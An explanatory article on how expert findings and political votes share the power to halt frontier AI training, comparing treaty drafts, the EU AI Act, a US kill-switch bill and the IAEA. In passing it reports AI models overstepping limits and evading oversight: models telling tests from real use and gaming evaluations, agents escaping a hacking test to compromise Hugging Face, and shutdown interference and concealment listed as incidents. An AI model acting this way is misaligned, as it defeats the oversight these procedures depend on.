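# Political ratification and override of expert findings that would halt AI training

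## How a halt decision is divided between experts and politicians

Political ratification and political override give a legislature, a minister or a council of states the final say on an expert finding. Both appear in plans for halting the training of advanced AI systems. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Some researchers want governments to be able to stop training partway, because a model may acquire a dangerous ability before it is finished or released. Using that power requires someone who can recognize the danger and someone with the authority to order a company to stop, and these can be different people. For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a technical body to coordinate restrictions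 and verification, under an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China.

A halt also needs a *trigger*, a condition agreed in advance that calls for stopping when it is met. The trigger can be an amount of computing power, which is fairly easy to measure, or something a model can do, which is harder to measure. Companies' safety policies already include something similar to the second kind, called "capability thresholds", which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as predefined capabilities at which a developer must add safety measures. The paper describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, but easier to evaluate than risk itself.

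### One case from test to resumption

Suppose a law's only trigger for a halt is that the model can give a person with no laboratory training enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. Two months into a company's training run, government evaluators test a saved copy of the model.

Evaluators cannot test for the trigger directly, since nobody would let an amateur try to build a bioweapon. Instead, they use stand-ins such as a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesize a pathogen, an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), or an uplift trial, in which volunteers attempt a difficult task with the model's help. The paper explains that such tests rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold, because choosing relevant tests takes an enormous amount of work on how an attack would unfold, the tests measure proxies, and evaluators cannot run them constantly.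 Developers therefore leave a safety buffer by setting the pass mark so that a model reaches it some distance before the threshold. They measure that distance in months or in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms). A newer difficulty, described by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, is that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

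In this case the model does very well on the exam. The volunteers do somewhat better with the model than without it, and several of the transcripts are hard to score. The evaluators pass everything to the *expert body*, here a panel of nine scientists, who after a week put the probability that the model has reached the trigger at about 30 percent. The panel must then issue a *finding*, a formal statement that the model has or has not reached the trigger. It finds that the model has, even though its members think it probably has not. This may seem odd, and much of the theory below starts from that oddity.

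The experts' finding goes to the *political body*, which answers to voters or governments. A *halt* is a binding order to stop a particular training run or all training of its class. Under a rule of *ratification*, the finding has no effect until the political body approves it, so training continues while the politicians deliberate. Under a rule of *override*, the halt takes effect and the politicians may cancel or suspend it. The political body may also make no decision, because it is in recess or deadlocked, or because its members don't want to be on record for either choice. In that case, the *default* in the law determines whether training stops.

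Suppose that four months after the halt takes effect, the company reports that it has removed the dangerous material from its training data and asks to resume. Someone has to decide whether to let it, and the rule for lifting a halt can differ from the rule for imposing one. A law could let the panel stop training alone but require a vote before training restarts. It could instead make the halt *provisional*, so that it starts at once and lapses after, say, sixty days unless the politicians confirm it. Either arrangement could lead to a *missed halt*, in which training continues although the model has reached the trigger, or a *mistaken halt*, in which training stops although the model has not reached it.

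### Four ways to divide the decision

Designers of a halt procedure have four basic arrangements to choose from.

| Arrangement | Immediate effect of a finding | If politicians do nothing | Who has to act to change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts decide alone | Training stops | It stays stopped | Opponents of the halt, by passing a new law |
| The finding waits for approval (ratification) | None | Training continues | Supporters of the halt |
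| The finding stands unless rejected (override) | Training stops | It stays stopped | Opponents of the halt |
| Politicians decide, experts advise | None | Training continues | Supporters of the halt |

Under both ratification and mere advice, training continues unless politicians act, but the procedures differ. Ratification puts a particular finding before the politicians for a yes or a no. Advice leaves them free to act without any finding, to do something other than what the experts had in mind, or never to take the matter up. The *International AI Safety Report* is an example of pure advice. More than a hundred experts contributed to it, and over thirty countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel, but it makes no specific policy recommendations.

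Letting experts decide alone and letting them decide subject to override are also more alike than they seem, because a legislature that creates an expert body can usually pass another law to undo what the body does. Congress passed special legislation to keep the sweetener saccharin on the market when regulators were about to remove it. An override is harder when experts decide alone, because it requires a new statute rather than a single vote under an existing procedure.

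Voting rules matter as much as the default. In a council of fifteen states that needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, to act, six states can block a halt if the finding needs approval. If the council instead uses a *reverse vote*, in which a proposal stands unless the same majority rejects it, six states can keep the halt in place against the other nine.

### What a political stage adds to accountability

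The usual argument for involving politicians is accountability, which covers three separate questions: who authorized the decision, who must give reasons for it, and whom the public can remove if it goes badly.

Experts have some authorization from the public. According to the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the American public has, through Congress, granted agencies the authority to restrict private actions such as the production and use of chemicals. A statutory AI panel would have the same kind of general mandate. A vote adds authorization to halt a particular company's training run and accept the resulting losses. This matters most when the legislators who wrote the law could not have foreseen the case.

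Adding a political stage does little by itself to ensure that a decision comes with reasons. Expert bodies commonly have to explain their findings. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003), which govern the setting of international food standards, require a risk assessment to state its uncertainties and assumptions and to record minority opinions. The Commission also asks those who act on the assessment to document their decisions, but that duty comes from a written rule. A legislature without such a rule can reject a finding by a vote without giving reasons, and two members who vote the same way may have different grounds.

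Politicians' main contribution to a halt decision is accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a panel of scientists. But voters need a decision to hold against the government, and if a finding lapses because nobody scheduled a vote, no member has a vote to answer for. Accountability is also weaker in a council of states, where each electorate can remove only its own government.

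Insulating the experts also has a drawback. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad describe a necessary trade-off between authority and autonomy in a public institution like science. On that view, a panel that can stop a training run on its own has the most authority of the four arrangements and the weakest claim to autonomy.

### Risk assessment and risk management

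The standard source for the idea that experts should make findings and politicians should make decisions is the National Research Council's 1983 report, commonly called the Red Book. Congress had asked for it after years of bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. The committee defined *risk assessment* as using the factual evidence to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. In *risk management*, officials weigh policy options and reach a decision by combining the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns. In the hypothetical case, the panel's 30 percent figure is part of risk assessment, and the choice to stop the run is part of risk management.

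The Red Book committee recommended a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and deciding how to manage them, but it rejected separate institutions for the two. It judged that moving assessment outside the regulatory agencies would make assessments less timely and disrupt useful communication, for uncertain benefits. It saw no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another. The Codex Commission later went somewhat further and asked for a "functional separation", while calling interaction between the two sides essential. An AI plan that puts the experts and the politicians in different bodies would therefore separate them more than the Red Book recommended, and it needs a further justification, such as protecting the experts from pressure.

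The committee thought that assessment also involved policy. In the first step alone, deciding whether a chemical causes harm, it counted 25 points at which the assessor has to make a judgment, such as whether benign tumors count as evidence of cancer, or how much statistical significance a study needs before its result counts as positive. Such judgments can have large consequences. An earlier National Research Council report had used three mathematical models to estimate what dose of a nitrosamine would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two of them gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, and the third gave 2.7, about ninety times the lowest figure. The Council's committee wrote that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of these choices. According to Lynn (1986), its project director, Lawrence McCray, called it "naive" to assume that one could separate matters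 of science from matters of value and leave the science to a scientific body.

### The objection from inductive risk

Philosophers had made the same point thirty years earlier by a different argument. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premises that scientists accept or reject hypotheses and that no evidence ever completely verifies one. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. An ethical judgment about the mistake is thus part of accepting a hypothesis. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive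 risk*.

A little arithmetic shows what this means for a halt. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the trigger, *M* the harm of a missed halt and *F* the harm of a mistaken one. A finding of "reached" carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and a finding of "not reached" carries one of *p* × *M*. The first loss is smaller whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed halt and a mistaken halt are equally bad, the panel should declare the trigger reached when it puts the probability above 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if a missed halt is nine times as bad, and rises to 75 percent if a mistaken halt is three times as bad. The panel that declared the trigger reached at 30 percent had read its evidence correctly, but it had also assumed that a missed halt was at least two and a third times as bad as a mistaken one, a comparison nobody had elected it to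 make.

Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956 that experts report only the probability of a hypothesis, without accepting or rejecting it. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability of 30 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30 percent, which also requires someone to judge the evidence sufficient. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* holds that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where choices of method add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the numbers, but that climate science does not meet these conditions. Dangerous-capability testing does not seem to meet them either, since it relies on proxies and the models may recognize a test. A probability can inform politicians who are going to decide anyway, but it cannot stop a training run by itself. If a law requires a halt when a threshold is "reached", somebody has to decide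 whether 30 percent counts as reaching it.

Brian MacGillivray has rejected the argument for risk assessment in particular and defended a value-free ideal. Hicks, Wright and Magnus (2020) reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that his criticism works against some formulations of the argument but leaves its essential concerns standing. For a halt decision, the argument seems hard to reject, whatever one concludes about science in general.

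### Setting the standard of proof in advance

Defenders of the division reply that the political body can fix the standard of proof before a case arises. Food regulators work this way on paper. FAO's *General principles of food safety risk management* defines "risk assessment policy" as guidelines for value judgments that may come up during an assessment, preferably settled beforehand and in collaboration with the assessors. The Codex Alimentarius Commission makes risk managers responsible for setting this policy. It also makes them, rather than the assessors, responsible for resolving how uncertainty affects the decision.

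An AI statute could do the same by instructing the panel to find the trigger reached whenever it puts the probability above 10 percent. A panel that estimates 30 percent would then only be applying a cutoff that legislators chose openly, before they knew whose training run would meet it. Other industries have roughly similar numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI usually uses capability thresholds instead, with no agreed probability attached.

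The wording of the standard also determines who bears the burden of proof when evidence is thin. The Codex Commission's rule is that it should not proceed to a standard when data on a risk are insufficient, though it may consider a weaker measure such as a code of practice. Several AI companies did nearly the reverse in 2025. They released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Much of the same evidence would lead to a halt under "halt unless the panel can exclude the danger" but not under "halt if the panel shows the danger".

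The reply deals well with the final step, from probability to finding. But Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used studies of dioxin to argue that scientists weigh errors in the same way earlier, when they choose a method, characterize their data and interpret them. Her later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), accepts values throughout inquiry and tries to constrain their role. In the hypothetical case, the 30 percent already depends on how the evaluators scored the doubtful transcripts and on what they compared the model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers use different baselines for this comparison when they measure added risk. Defining a word can also be a policy choice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to look for "substantial" increases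 in risk, and then defines substantial as anything greater than detectable.

Politicians can extend their control further into the assessment through what the Red Book committee called inference guidelines, which are choices among methods that an agency makes once and then applies to every case. The committee wanted the guidelines to stay flexible enough for unusual evidence, but every permitted departure leaves a judgment to the assessors. Departures would probably be frequent in AI, since models increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests and evaluators have to keep changing the tests. Any finding that reaches a political body will therefore still depend partly on how the assessors weighed possible errors. This gives legislators a legitimate reason to ask how the panel scored the doubtful transcripts, though legislators who simply want the training run to continue can ask the same question.

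## Who finds and who decides in current AI proposals and laws

Few laws establish who may stop an AI system. Perez, in *The Law of Stop* (2026), surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. Detailed procedures for halting training appear instead in researchers' proposals, which differ on how much of the decision politicians should keep.

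### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to postpone artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that chips perform. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many. So the decision to ban the largest runs comes before anyone has examined a particular model. The MIRI team would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before a model is trained.

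Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report or approval. Expert findings matter mainly for runs between that level and the level at which runs are banned. The developer's government must report such a run to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's expert body, and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computing power. Training can't start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically at the facility, approve the run in writing. Either can demand changes, or block the run by refusing or not answering, so each country can prevent a run in the other's data centers.

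During training, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model. Under Article IV.2(e), it can also pause the run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This is a low standard of proof. The nine scientists in the hypothetical case, who put the probability of danger at 30 percent, would only have to be worried, without declaring that the model had reached a threshold.

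The political body is an Executive Council, modeled on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its first members are the United States and China, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, they may remain its only members. The Council needs consensus for anything proactive, but any single member can veto a decision of the technical body, including a pause. Article III sets no deadline for a veto and does not require reasons. It also does not exclude a member from the decision when one of its own companies is doing the training. The United States can therefore veto a pause on an American company's run and let training continue, and China can do the same for a Chinese company. Since most frontier development takes place in these two countries, the government with the most to lose from a halt will usually be able to cancel it.

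If the United States vetoes a pause and China thinks the run is dangerous, China can raise a formal concern, which the United States must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. China can then ask the Council to find a violation, but that would probably require consensus, including the agreement of the United States. There may also be no violation to find, since inspectors from both countries approved the run before it began. China's remaining option is Article XII, which allows a state with credible evidence of a forbidden attempt at superintelligence to take "Protective Actions". These can go as far as cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, and the Council reviews them afterwards. The voting rules therefore impose no penalty for an override, and any deterrent comes from what the other superpower might do in response.

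Scher and colleagues concede so much to the two countries because they think no agreement can work unless both join, and they expect powerful states to join only if it serves their security and economic interests. The draft does leave the experts one way to make a veto embarrassing, since the Director-General, who heads the technical body, may publish detailed information about tests if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The Council appoints the Director-General and can recall them, though a recall would presumably need both countries to agree.

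The same text sets the opposite default for urgent changes to the compute limits. The Director-General can change the limits at once when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can withhold approval. Suppose a new algorithm lets developers build dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, and the Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. A state that wants training to continue would have to veto a pause openly, because a pause stays in force if neither government acts. It can defeat the lower limit by doing nothing for thirty days, after which the old limit returns and the larger runs become possible again.

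There is a reasonable case for treating compute limits and pauses differently, because a limit is a general rule for every country in the agreement, and governments usually want to approve general rules themselves. But a pause can work much like a general rule here, because the technical body can pause a whole class of runs. If the lower limit lapsed and monitoring had found something worrisome, the body could pause every run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, with no expiry date.

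A pause lasts until the technical body decides that training can safely proceed. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including a decision to resume. If so, China could keep an American run stopped after the experts had cleared it, unless the United States vetoed the pause. A government that discovers a run on its territory above the limits must stop it at once, and only the technical body can let it start again.

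An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Executive Council has fifteen members, none with a veto: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions require a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the Director-General and granting exemptions from the training limits require two-thirds. Here too, emergency changes to the limits lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. If the members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough to keep a tighter limit in force.

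The two versions also differ on how a run begins. In the earlier *Article IV*, approval is automatic if the international agency does not respond to a report within thirty days, although the agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice. It can pause a run on the same grounds as in the later draft, and presumably a majority of the Council could reverse the pause. The November draft therefore makes it harder to start a run but much easier for one state to undo a pause.

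### Safety institutes that can pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" without any political vote on a halt. AI safety institutes, which Britain, Japan and several other countries have set up to test advanced models, would choose the amount of computing power above which oversight begins, approve the intervals for testing during development, and determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. The abstract gives them "authority to pause development", but the detailed recommendations are a little weaker. Once an institute finds the risk unacceptable, the member states "should ensure" the pause, and they bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing it.

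A government that disagrees with a finding could not vote to reject it, but it could decline to enforce the pause. That would breach the treaty, so an override would be riskier than under the MIRI draft, where a veto is lawful. How much riskier depends on whether other members would notice and respond.

The proposal also leaves a gap in the standard of proof. An institute "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause arises when the institute determines that the model does pose one. An institute that estimates a 30 percent chance that the model poses an unacceptable risk may be unable to reach either conclusion, and the recommendations do not specify what happens to the training run in the meantime.

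Scholefield and colleagues also report that the proposals they reviewed differ on the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need evidence of danger before they intervene. He suggests working backwards from a result that would persuade them, such as a randomized trial of whether people without expertise could create a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil, by contrast, want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. Righetti's advice makes the most sense where a finding has to win a vote, because legislators can dismiss a score on a multiple-choice exam more easily than such a trial. But the trial would take longer, and training would continue in the meantime.

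National institutes raise another problem, similar to a state's veto over halts on its own companies. The most thorough tests need access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may get that access only for models developed in its own country, in which case the other members would have to accept its results. The finding on an American model would then come from an American institute, which answers to the American government. Governments can also change an institute's purpose. Perez notes that the United States reconstituted its AI Safety Institute in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

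### A panel's declaration and a one-month pause

Forethought, a research organization, has sketched a plan in which politicians commit themselves before experts make a finding. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once a panel of leading experts decided that an "intelligence explosion" had begun. This is a period in which AI accelerates technological development about as much as the industrial revolution did. The panel would use technical benchmarks, investment figures and macroeconomic indicators as guidelines, but would make the final decision itself.

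During the month, it would hold a convention to draft treaties on the problems ahead, including any restrictions on further AI development. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, though the United States would be expected to keep the final say. The politicians would thus decide what to do next without voting on whether the panel was right.

If the convention fails to reach an agreement, the halt ends after a month and training resumes, although the participants could extend the convention if they needed more time. Delegates who want training to resume can therefore refuse to agree, much as a Council member can let a lower compute limit lapse.

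The sketch does not legally bind the United States to its promise, but Forethought suggests a way to penalize breaking it. Machine learning researchers could form a union whose members agree to continue their research after the threshold only if the government keeps to the plan. If the government overrode the panel, the country would then lose some of its researchers' work. This threat would weaken as AI systems took over more of that work, and the takeover may be well advanced by the time the panel makes its declaration.

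The plan has other limits, several of which its author concedes. If AI went from the threshold to enormous power in days or weeks, a convention would come too late, unless agreements made beforehand started the pause immediately. If the leading country were only a few months ahead, it might be unwilling to pause for even one month. A benchmark could also lead the panel to declare an intelligence explosion when there wasn't one, as one reader warned, but the mistaken halt would be short.

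### Assessors who estimate, and a government that sets the limit

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the summer of 2026, is more optimistic about how long the United States could pause without losing its lead. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. On those figures, the United States could pause for a month and stay ahead.

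The group's proposal has four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which would require no finding about any particular model. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. A second option would set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent. A third would let companies use AI for AI research only if the models were some months old.

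The fourth option, which the group considers ideal if the government had time to prepare, relies on expert findings. Several outside organizations would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees have. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and the official figure would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company. The government would set the limit, such as 1 percent a month. A company over the limit would have to reduce its risk, whether by slowing down, withdrawing a suspect model or switching to a safer but less efficient design.

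This comes close to setting the standard of proof in advance, and the example shows that choosing the cutoff is a large part of the decision. The group supposes that an unrestricted race would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that its scheme could reduce this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, it arrives at a limit of roughly 1 percent risk per company per month. Over eighteen months, three companies at that limit would run a combined risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. The limit sounds strict but would accept nearly even odds of catastrophe, and it's hard to see why a panel of assessors should make that choice for everyone else.

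The government would also never have to reject a finding, because it could let a company continue by raising the limit and leaving the assessors' estimate alone. AI Futures Project expects the limit to move and suggests relaxing it if China accelerates. Such a change would at least apply to all companies and be visible to the public.

The group is more worried about abuse in the risk estimates. It warns that a system based on risk assessments is less robust to "government malice and/or incompetence" than a rule about computing power. A compute rule applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. An official might still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could compare the company's actual computing use with the rule. A risk estimate depends entirely on the assessor's judgment, and nobody could prove that the judgment was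 biased. Companies would also pressure the assessors. The choice of assessors and their weights seems especially open to manipulation, because a government could change the average estimate without asking any assessor to alter a number.

### The EU AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

The European Union's AI Act lets an expert panel warn of risks but gives it no power to halt anything. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission may then investigate, for instance by requesting documents or evaluating the model. Under Article 93, it may request that the developer take measures, such as reducing a serious systemic risk, or that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it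 or recall it.

Under the four arrangements, the alert counts as advice, because the model stays on the market if the Commission does nothing. The procedure leaves the decision to the Commission rather than the experts, and the Commission is less directly answerable to voters than a minister or legislature. The strongest measures concern the market, and neither article mentions an order to stop a training run, although the Commission might try to read one into its power to request risk reduction.

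The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026, has the Secretary of Homeland Security, rather than a panel, make the finding. The Secretary acts through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, they can order the company to take proportionate action, up to shutting the system down.

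The definition of an incident includes unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, and pursuit of goals that the developer or operator did not intend. In each case, the conduct must already have occurred outside structured testing. A model's high score on a pathogen exam would not qualify, even if it alarmed the evaluators.

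Under the bill, the company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to rule, and if the Secretary does not rule by then, the petition is denied. The company also has sixty days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Violating an order can cost up to $20 million a day. Congress receives a report but does not vote on the order.

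One official would therefore make the finding, issue the order and hear the first appeal against it. This is fast and makes clear who is to blame. But the only independent check is a court, and the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for switching a system back on. The actions the bill lists are stopping a system from answering, cutting off some or all of its users, and shutting it down. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include training. The bill also applies only to companies that already offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

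### The June 2026 directive against two Anthropic models

The US government has already used its powers over exports to force a company to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted that Anthropic had given to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

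In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a method of getting around a model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence of one. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities. All were previously known, and the company found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model, and that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear,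 and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic had an obvious stake in this account. The government may have had better evidence than it shared. Cyber Security News (2026) traces the concern to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency, so the order may well rest on some expert assessment. But nobody published a finding, so outsiders could not tell whether the halt was mistaken, and Anthropic could not answer the case against it point by point.

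The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 back to selected organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Before that, according to Perez, the company had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Perez calls this a structured reopening conditioned on evidence, which existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect. But no rule had required these stages. The company negotiated them with the department that had stopped it, so another company could not rely on the same treatment.

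An executive order from about a week earlier did not provide the authority either. It recognizes the risks of frontier AI, but Perez points out that it does not settle who may halt a deployment, and that its section on frontier models states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing them. The government also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied under protest, DW reported. Such a request leaves even less to review than the Anthropic directive did, because there is no finding or legal act to challenge.

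### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

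The auditors could become an important source of findings, but a voluntary accord gives neither them nor the government legal power to order a halt. If an auditor concludes that a model is dangerous, the company decides whether to stop. A company that refused would break a promise to the president, which might have other consequences, but it would not break a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

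The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House is considering binding regulation. If the auditors' reports went to a board with legal powers, the United States would have both an expert body and a political body. It would then need a rule for what happens when the board does nothing.

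### Which of these reach training

The table compares the procedures from the moment someone makes a finding or issues an order.

| Procedure | Who makes the finding | What it triggers | If politicians then do nothing | Who can block or undo it | How activity resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, pause | Technical body | Pause in training | Training stays stopped | The US or China alone | Technical body deems it safe |
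| MIRI draft, emergency limit | Director-General | Lower limit on training at once | Old limit returns after 30 days | The US or China alone | The lower limit lapses |
| Earlier draft, pause | International agency | Pause in training | Training stays stopped | Presumably a Council majority | Agency deems it safe |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes | Duty on states to pause development | Training may continue, in breach of the treaty | Nobody lawfully | No separate rule |
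| Forethought plan | Expert panel | One-month pause in frontier development | Training resumes after the month | The US, by breaking its promise | The month ends without an extension |
| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Outside assessors | Duty on the company to reduce risk | The limit still applies | The government, by raising the limit | The estimate falls below the limit |
| EU AI Act | Scientific panel | Alert to the Commission | The model stays on the market | The Commission | Commission decides |
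| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order to restrict or shut down a system | The order stands | The Secretary or a federal court | No rule |
| June 2026 directive | Commerce Department, without a published finding | Suspension of access | The order stands | Commerce Department | Department lifts the controls |
| White House Accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | No legal consequence | The company carries on | The company | The company decides |

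Every procedure in the table that clearly covers training is a proposal. The EU AI Act and the June directive have legal force, but they govern a model's availability, as would the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed it. The Accord's auditors may examine training, but they cannot stop it. If evaluators became alarmed two months into a run, as in the hypothetical case, none of these laws would give them a clear way to get it halted. A government might threaten to keep the finished model off the market, which would give the company a financial reason to stop, but the company could keep training and use the model internally.

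Unreleased AI systems can already cause trouble outside the company testing them. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, about twelve hundred OpenAI agents escaped an internal test of their hacking abilities and reached the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied, because the bill excludes what happens in structured testing, and lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion covers agents that started in a test and ended up on another company's servers.

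## Findings that wait for approval: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was the model for the MIRI draft's Executive Council, but the IAEA's default is the reverse of the draft's rule for pauses. Inspectors' findings have no effect until the Board votes on them. Even then, no one can order a country to stop until a second political body, the UN Security Council, acts. There are more than thirty years of decisions by which to judge this two-stage ratification.

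### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material, a system called safeguards. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff, or secretariat. The Director General must pass the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and it "shall" report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board has no deadline for either step.

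Thirty-five states sit on the Board. The outgoing Board picks those most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the others by region. Each state has one vote, none has a veto, and a simple majority of those present and voting is enough. The Statute does not bar an accused state that holds a seat from voting on its own case. Abstentions don't count, so a resolution can pass with the support of less than half the Board, as one on Syria did in 2011.

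| Date | State | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1993 | North Korea | Non-compliance, with a report to the Security Council | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 September 2005 | Iran | Non-compliance, report postponed | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Iran | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 June 2011 | Syria | Non-compliance, with a report to the Security Council | 17 | 6 | 11 |
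| 12 June 2025 | Iran | Non-compliance, report postponed | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 9 September 2026 | Iran | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

If a state ignores the Board, the Board can cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of materials supplied through the agency, but it cannot close an enrichment plant. The Security Council can issue a binding order and back it with sanctions. That takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it.

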